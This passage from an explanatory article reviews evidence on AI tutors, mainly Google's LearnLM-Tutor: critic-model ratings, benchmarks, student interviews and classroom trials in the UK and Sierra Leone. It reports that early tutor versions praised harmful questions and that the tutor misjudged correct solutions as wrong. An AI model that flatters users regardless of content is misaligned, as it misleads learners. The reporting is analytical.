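| Adapts to the user's request | 89% | 87% |
| Recognises correct answers | 71% | 82% |
| Recognises incorrect answers | 69% | 71% |
| Experts: accuracy | 63% | 67% |
| Experts: helpfulness and relevance | 65% | 77% |
| Experts: quality of the questions | 42% | 46% |

The experts preferred LearnLM-Tutor to Gemini 1.0 in about 68 percent of the comparisons with a winner, a ratio of 2.11 to 1. The non-experts' ratio was almost the same, at 2.13 to 1. This is some of the better evidence that the fine-tuning helped, because both groups and most of the automatic measures favoured LearnLM-Tutor. But the tutor mainly improved at running a quiz. It still failed to recognise 29 percent of incorrect answers, hardly better than Gemini, and the experts rated both tutors' questions poorly.

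The homework test used problems with definite solutions, in an easy set (arithmetic for grades 1 to 5) and a hard set (topics such as probability, up to early college level). Critics checked whether the tutor recognised a correct solution, noticed a mistake in a partly correct one, said what the mistake was, gave a hint for fixing it and acknowledged the parts that were right. LearnLM-Tutor was better than Gemini at finding mistakes, worse at recognising correct solutions and about equal at acknowledging the correct parts of a flawed solution.

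A student who is told that a correct solution is wrong may waste time looking for an error or abandon a sound method. The misconceptions task could not have revealed this problem because every learner message in it contained a mistake. A tutor that always found fault would have earned full marks. The quiz results were different, with LearnLM-Tutor recognising more correct answers than Gemini. This may be because checking a multi-step solution is harder than checking a quiz answer.

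### Praise for harmful questions

Critics also detected a safety problem caused by the teaching data. In many of the training conversations, the tutor responded warmly to a learner's question to encourage more questions. Early versions of the tutor also responded warmly to harmful questions. One reply began "That's a great question, I'm glad you're thinking about this!" before declining the question as off-topic.

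The team wrote a set of harmful questions and had PaLM 2.0 check whether each reply contained praise or was otherwise positive. M0 failed 73 percent of the time, M1 47 percent, M2 43 percent, M3 8 percent and M4 2 percent. The failure rate fell most with M3, the first version trained on safety examples for tutoring. The team had also removed praise for off-topic questions from the training data.

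Critics are best suited to tasks like detecting praise in replies to harmful questions. Praise is easy to recognise, and no teacher would want it in such a reply, so the task requires no judgement about teaching. The failure also shows why the team needed separate tests for warmth and safety. The positive-tone critic passes only enthusiastic replies, so a developer who looked only at that score would have had a reason to keep the praise.

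### Model judgements and what pupils learned

Later research compared language models' ratings of teaching with how much pupils learned. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) had 16 language models, including Google's LearnLM, rate transcripts of mathematics lessons taught by human teachers to fourth and fifth graders in the United States. Trained raters had already scored videos of the same lessons. The data also included a value-added measure for each teacher, which estimates how much more or less the teacher's pupils improved over the year than expected for similar pupils.

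Hardy and Kim compared lessons in pairs. If a model rated lesson A above lesson B, they checked whether the human raters did too, and whether teacher A's pupils had made larger gains. They summarised the results with Kendall's tau, which, leaving ties aside, is:

τ = (pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) ÷ all pairs

Tau is 1 if two measures put every pair of lessons in the same order and −1 if they put every pair in opposite orders. A tau of −0.2 means they agree on 40 percent of pairs and disagree on 60 percent.

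The models agreed with each other more than with the human experts, and they often rated teaching higher where pupils gained less. The median tau between individual models' ratings of how well a teacher dealt with pupils' errors and pupils' learning was about −0.15, after a correction for noise in the learning measure. Combining models made the mismatch worse. When Hardy and Kim gave more weight to models that had done well on tests of teaching knowledge, the median fell to about −0.28. Counting only unanimous verdicts didn't help. The choice of model explained 4.8 percent of the variation in error, and the choice of prompt explained 1.0 percent. Hardy and Kim suspect that the models share a bias from similar training data, which contains very little real classroom talk.

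Human raters were not much better at predicting learning. In Hardy and Kim's preliminary checks on four teaching skills, tau between experts' ratings and pupils' gains ranged from 0.02 to 0.12. At 0.02, the ratings and gains agree on the order of 51 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent by chance. Low values are unsurprising when a rating covers one short stretch of a lesson and the gains reflect a whole year. The study therefore shows that the models' ratings were a poor guide to which teachers' pupils learned more, but it doesn't prove that the models preferred bad teaching.

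The task was also harder than the one Google gave its critics. Rating a teacher's handling of errors from 1 to 3 requires much more judgement than checking whether a reply mentions a known mistake, and a class discussion is quite different from a tutoring chat. PaLM 2.0 may well have answered its yes-or-no questions accurately. More relevant is that models whose ratings were closer to the experts' did not track learning any better, and some tracked it worse. Jurenka and colleagues validated their critics by showing that the scores rose along with teachers' ratings, which on this evidence is a weak indication of whether students would learn more.

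### Tests that depend on the moment

A fixed rule such as "don't reveal the answer" also doesn't account for students sometimes needing more help. In August 2026, Ai2, a nonprofit AI research institute, released a preview of TutorMoments, a test meant to address this (Ai2, 2026). Experienced mathematics teachers read transcripts of real tutoring and marked moments when the tutor had to choose between making a problem easier to approach and pushing the student to think harder. A language model takes over as tutor from that point, while another plays the student.

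Ai2's *TutorMoments-Preview* covers 520 such moments, half requiring more support and half more challenge, so a tutor can't do well by always withholding help. Models prompted only to tutor well tended to help too much. The human tutors in the original sessions responded as needed in 46 percent of the support cases and 18 percent of the challenge cases. These figures probably understate how well the tutors usually taught, because the teachers deliberately picked moments that could have gone better.

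Google's critics judged one reply at a time, so they could not show whether a tutor remembers a student's difficulties or returns to a topic before the student forgets it. EduClaw-Bench tests tutoring over 30 simulated days. Its simulated learners draw on knowledge-tracing data, real records of students' right and wrong answers that researchers use to estimate what each student knows. According to Edtech Insiders' *New Tutoring Benchmarks Continue to Reveal Gaps in AI Models*, almost no combination of model and agent software tutored well for the whole period. The models included OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Alibaba's Qwen.

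These results depend on how closely the simulated students resemble real ones. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a survey of research on AI tutors, calls this dependence the most overlooked problem in the field. A language model prompted to act as a struggling student may understand an explanation that would confuse a real one. *StudentSim* (2026) adds that the same general model often plays the student and judges the student's progress, so errors in how it represents learning could affect both. It instead trains the simulator on the behaviour of real students. Experts rated a tutor trained with this simulator as more accurate, better at guiding and more personalised than one trained with a prompted student. A simulator based on knowledge-tracing data, like EduClaw-Bench's, is better grounded than one based on a prompt alone, but right and wrong answers don't show whether a student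 was bored, confused or about to give up.

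## What happened when students used the tutors

### HallMate at Arizona State

Only one of the seven measures in the 2024 report involved students using LearnLM-Tutor for a course they were taking. The course was Introduction to Programming in Arizona State University's Study Hall programme, and students reached the tutor through an extension called HallMate. Of the 113 learners who opted in, 74 used it, and Jurenka and colleagues interviewed ten of the active users. Nine preferred HallMate to other kinds of support, and one student called it "a helpful friend that knows a lot about one subject". Five doubted its answers or checked them, and three were not confident they could keep coding without it.

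The team interviewed active users, so it did not hear from students who had tried HallMate and given up. Nine of the students interviewed preferred it, so the share among all 74 users could be anywhere from 12 percent, if nobody outside the interviews agreed with them, to 99 percent, if everybody did. Interviews are better for finding problems than for measuring how common they are. Three students felt unable to code alone, which is reason enough to investigate dependence, especially since the one significant result from the paid learners was that LearnLM-Tutor left them more confident of applying the material by themselves. But beginners often lack confidence, and without a comparison group there is no way to tell whether HallMate raised or lowered it. Without a test, there is also no way to tell whether the three students really were unable to code alone.

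One conversation the team published shows how hard it is to tell from a transcript whether a student has learned. A student's Java program wouldn't compile because one line tried to take a character from a whole number instead of from a piece of text. LearnLM-Tutor explained this mistake and suggested a correction. It missed a second error in the same line, which joined two characters with the symbol for "and" instead of checking that they were equal. With only the tutor's correction, the program still wouldn't have compiled. The student found the other error by trial and error, said the tutor's tip had made a big difference to their understanding, and then explained the relevant command in their own words when the tutor asked. The omission may even have helped this student, who had to work out the rest alone, but a less persistent student might have given up.

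### The objection from learning scientists

Jeremy Roschelle, Elizabeth McLaughlin and Kenneth Koedinger published their criticism, *Beyond Benchmarks: Responsible AI in Education Needs Learning Sciences*, in *Communications of the ACM* in December 2025. Roschelle is co-executive director of learning science research at the education nonprofit Digital Promise, according to *As they face conflicting messages about AI, some advice for educators*. Koedinger, of Carnegie Mellon University, has spent much of his career on intelligent tutoring systems, which guided students through exercises long before chatbots.

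The 2024 version of the report was harsh about both learning science and intelligent tutoring systems. Its section on learning science, titled "Lack of universal best pedagogical practices", quoted the psychologist Robert Slavin's remark that, at the dawn of the 21st century, educational research was "finally entering the 20th century". The team wrote that theories of teaching were often based on inconclusive evidence. They also wrote that intelligent tutoring systems tended to be rule-based expert systems, an older kind of AI, and that it "remains unclear" whether they could meaningfully affect teaching and learning.

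In the revised version, Jurenka and colleagues credit the three critics in a first-page footnote. They retitled and rewrote the sections on learning science and educational technology, removed the Slavin quotation, and now call recent tutoring systems "hybrid". They also urge developers to engage with learning scientists. In 2024 they had cited Koedinger's own synthesis of principles of instruction as a sign that studies of teaching overlapped little. They now cite it in a passage that credits learning science with some stable findings.

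These changes improve the background but add no evidence about LearnLM-Tutor. The revised abstract still includes the claim that educators and learners "consistently preferred" it on several dimensions, which is generous given that learners' answers differed significantly on only one question out of seven. The introduction still describes learning science as lacking a shared framework for evaluation. The original dismissal of tutoring systems was also awkward, because the evidence on whether they worked, though mixed by the team's own account, was at least about effects on learning. None of the seven measures provided evidence of that kind.

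### A supervised tutor in UK classrooms

By the time the criticism appeared, the LearnLM team had already run a trial that measured learning. The team ran it with Eedi, a mathematics platform that hundreds of UK secondary schools use in lessons, and together they published the results as *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025). The trial lasted seven weeks in May and June 2025 and involved 165 students aged 13 to 15 in five schools.

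Eedi's lessons consist of short units of multiple-choice questions, and a student who gets the first question of a unit wrong receives help. The researchers randomly assigned 91 students to get this help as a pre-written hint about their particular mistake, and 74 to get it from a tutor by chat. For each tutoring session, the platform chose at random between a human tutor working alone and LearnLM with a human tutor supervising. The supervisor read every message LearnLM drafted, then approved, edited or replaced it before the student saw it. The chat looked the same to students in both cases.

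| After a wrong answer, students who… | Pre-written hint | Human tutor alone | LearnLM, supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got the same question right on the second try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Got any question right before the unit ended | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Got the first question of the next unit right | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The first row is weak evidence of learning. The student has just discussed the question with a tutor and knows that one of the four options is wrong, so even a guess succeeds a third of the time. The last row is more informative because the student faces a new topic without help. Students with human tutors outperformed those given hints by 26 percentage points on the second try, but by only 4.5 points on the next topic. Judging tutoring by the second try alone would have greatly overestimated how much of the benefit carried over to new topics.

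Supervised LearnLM was 5.5 points ahead of human tutors alone on the next topic, with a 95 percent credible interval from −1.4 to +12.4. Under the researchers' statistical model, there is a 93.6 percent probability that the true difference favours LearnLM. The researchers call the advantage "clear", which is too strong for an interval that includes zero, though the data make a large disadvantage for LearnLM unlikely. They also describe the students' understanding as more durable, but they measured it at the start of the next unit and did not test the students again weeks later.

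Human tutors supervised LearnLM and approved 76.4 percent of its 3,617 drafts with no changes or a change of one or two characters, often to remove an emoji. A later review found five factual errors and nothing harmful. But in nearly a quarter of cases, the student received something noticeably different from LearnLM's draft. The trial therefore compared human tutors with human tutors who had LearnLM's drafts to work from, and it can't show how LearnLM would have done alone. LearnLM also had an easier job than most tutors, because its prompt included the student's wrong answer and an explanation of the misconception behind it.

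The tutors' edits are some of the best evidence on the 2024 rubrics. They most often edited a draft to adjust the pace before the student became exasperated. This was the reason for 44.3 percent of edits, or about one in nine of all the messages LearnLM wrote. LearnLM tended to keep asking questions after a student had found the answer, and one tutor summed up the typical reaction as "No, I've got it. I know what I'm doing. Can I go now?" In teachers' ratings, LearnLM-Tutor had beaten Gemini 1.0 most clearly on asking questions and making the student think. Yet the tutors who edited the drafts also praised LearnLM's questions, and three of the five interviewed said they had picked up new ways of teaching from it. If they used these in their own sessions, the measured gap between the two kinds of tutoring would have shrunk.

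Students who had a tutor rated the help 3.9 out of 5, and those who had hints rated it 3.6. Only 27 students answered the survey, so this difference could easily be noise, but the difference in how often students corrected their mistakes was large and clear.

### Eight weeks of mathematics in Sierra Leone

Google's next trial was much bigger, and an outside organisation set the test. Zoubin Ghahramani announced the results in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (2026). The details are in *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), a technical report by the LearnLM team and Fab AI, which led the impact evaluation. The trial enrolled 1,763 students in grades 7 and 8 at 12 schools. It tested Guided Learning, a feature of the Gemini app that leads students through a topic with questions and small steps and is meant to avoid giving them the answers.

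The researchers randomly assigned half of the mathematics classes in each school and grade to use Guided Learning in two of their four weekly lessons for eight weeks. The AEA RCT Registry, where the team had filed its plans beforehand, lists 24 classes in each group. In a Guided Learning lesson, the teacher introduced the topic, pairs of students worked through it with Gemini on a shared device, and the class then discussed what they had learned. The other classes had their usual mathematics lessons. All the teachers had taken the same one-day training, and many taught both kinds of class.

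Oxford MeasurEd, an education research consultancy, wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which students had used Gemini. Students in Guided Learning classes scored 0.258 standard deviations higher than the others, after adjusting for starting scores. This is like moving a student from the 50th percentile to the 60th. The team also converts this eight-week gain into 1.2 to 1.7 years of extra progress. The conversion implies that a typical year in low- and middle-income countries adds only 0.15 to 0.22 standard deviations, which is why a modest test gain converts into so much school time. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.027 to 0.488, so on the same conversion the true effect could be from less than a fifth of a year to between two and three years.

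The interval is wide because the researchers assigned whole classes, and 48 classes provide much less information than 1,763 individually assigned students would. The estimate also depends somewhat on the adjustment. Without it, the gain was 0.216 and no longer statistically significant, but adjusting was the right choice because the Guided Learning classes had started slightly behind.

The team gives a higher figure, 0.380, for the effect of completing the requested 12 hours, which 69 percent of students in the Guided Learning classes did. This calculation credits the whole gain to those students and assumes that someone who did ten hours gained nothing. The team's other estimate, 0.016 per hour, implies an effect of about 0.19 for 12 hours, half as much. The overall figure of 0.258 is safer because it depends on neither assumption.

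Students who began with stronger mathematics gained more. The team's estimates imply that a student who started one standard deviation above the average gained about 0.45, compared with about 0.06 for a student who started one standard deviation below. The team writes that new educational tools frequently widen such gaps and that it hopes to narrow them. It suspects that weak reading holds some students back, though in this trial the gain hardly varied with reading scores.

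More surprisingly, the appendix shows that grade 8 classes gained about 0.35 standard deviations from Guided Learning, while grade 7 classes did slightly worse with it than without it (−0.078). The grade 7 result is statistically significant, but it rests on only 16 classes, and the usual methods tend to understate the uncertainty with so few. The evidence is therefore too weak to conclude that Gemini harmed younger students, but the average gain came entirely from the older ones. The team tested the effects of grade and starting score separately, so if the older students also started with higher scores, the difference between grades could account for part of the apparent advantage of stronger students.

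The trial also doesn't isolate what Gemini contributed. Students in the Guided Learning classes used tablets or computers, worked in pairs, and had lessons that their teachers had planned around the new format. The teachers reported students rushing to class, and some of that enthusiasm might fade after a term. *Teaching with Gemini* acknowledges the teachers' role, calling their contributions "as essential" as the opportunities that Gemini introduced. Ordinary lessons are the right comparison for a school deciding whether to adopt the whole arrangement. To find out whether the tutor's way of teaching mattered, the researchers would have needed a third group that did the same lessons with an ordinary chatbot or with worksheets.

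### Connecting the ratings to learning

Neither trial validates the 2024 ratings. In 2024, teachers rated a version of Gemini 1.0 that talked unsupervised with paid adults or with experts playing students. In the UK trial, LearnLM was a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, and a qualified teacher checked each message. In Sierra Leone, students used Gemini 2.5 Pro and then Gemini 3.0 Pro in lessons that a teacher ran. Good results in these trials could mean that the team's idea of good teaching was sound all along, that later models were more capable, or that the teachers made the difference.

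Raters compared AI tutors with each other, but both trials compared AI with something else, so even a trial of LearnLM-Tutor itself would not have been enough if it had used the same comparisons. A direct test would randomly assign students to two AI tutors that raters had scored differently, keep the lessons the same, and later test everyone without help. If the better tutor raised scores by 0.1 standard deviations, detecting this 80 percent of the time would take about 1,570 students per tutor, assuming the researchers assigned students individually and had no earlier scores to adjust for. The 2024 comparison of learners' opinions had 60 people in total. The number of students needed largely explains why developers rely on ratings, which they can collect for every new version.

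The Sierra Leone trial collected both tutoring conversations and test scores, but the researchers couldn't match conversations to individual scores because students shared devices. The team had another Gemini model classify the messages in 7,421 conversations. It labelled 76.4 percent of the tutor's messages as questions that guided the student and only 2.1 percent as direct solutions, which is excellent tutoring by the standards of the 2024 rubrics. Nobody knows, though, whether students who got more guiding questions learned more. The survey *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* concludes that AI tutoring can improve learning, but that high scores for teaching quality are "insufficient by themselves" to establish that it has.

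Results with other tutors have been mixed. The report on the UK trial, *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, cites several studies in which generative AI taught effectively. It also cites a 2025 study of high school mathematics by Bastani and colleagues, *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, as evidence that AI tutors can do harm when they lack teaching safeguards.

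Google and Fab AI are running further trials of Guided Learning in several countries. In August 2026, Khawar, Roman Munoz and Valdes Aspillaga registered *Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning*, a trial of science scores in Indian schools. The LearnLM team plans to link specific tutoring moves to learning outcomes in future trials, which could finally show whether the behaviours that raters reward help students learn.
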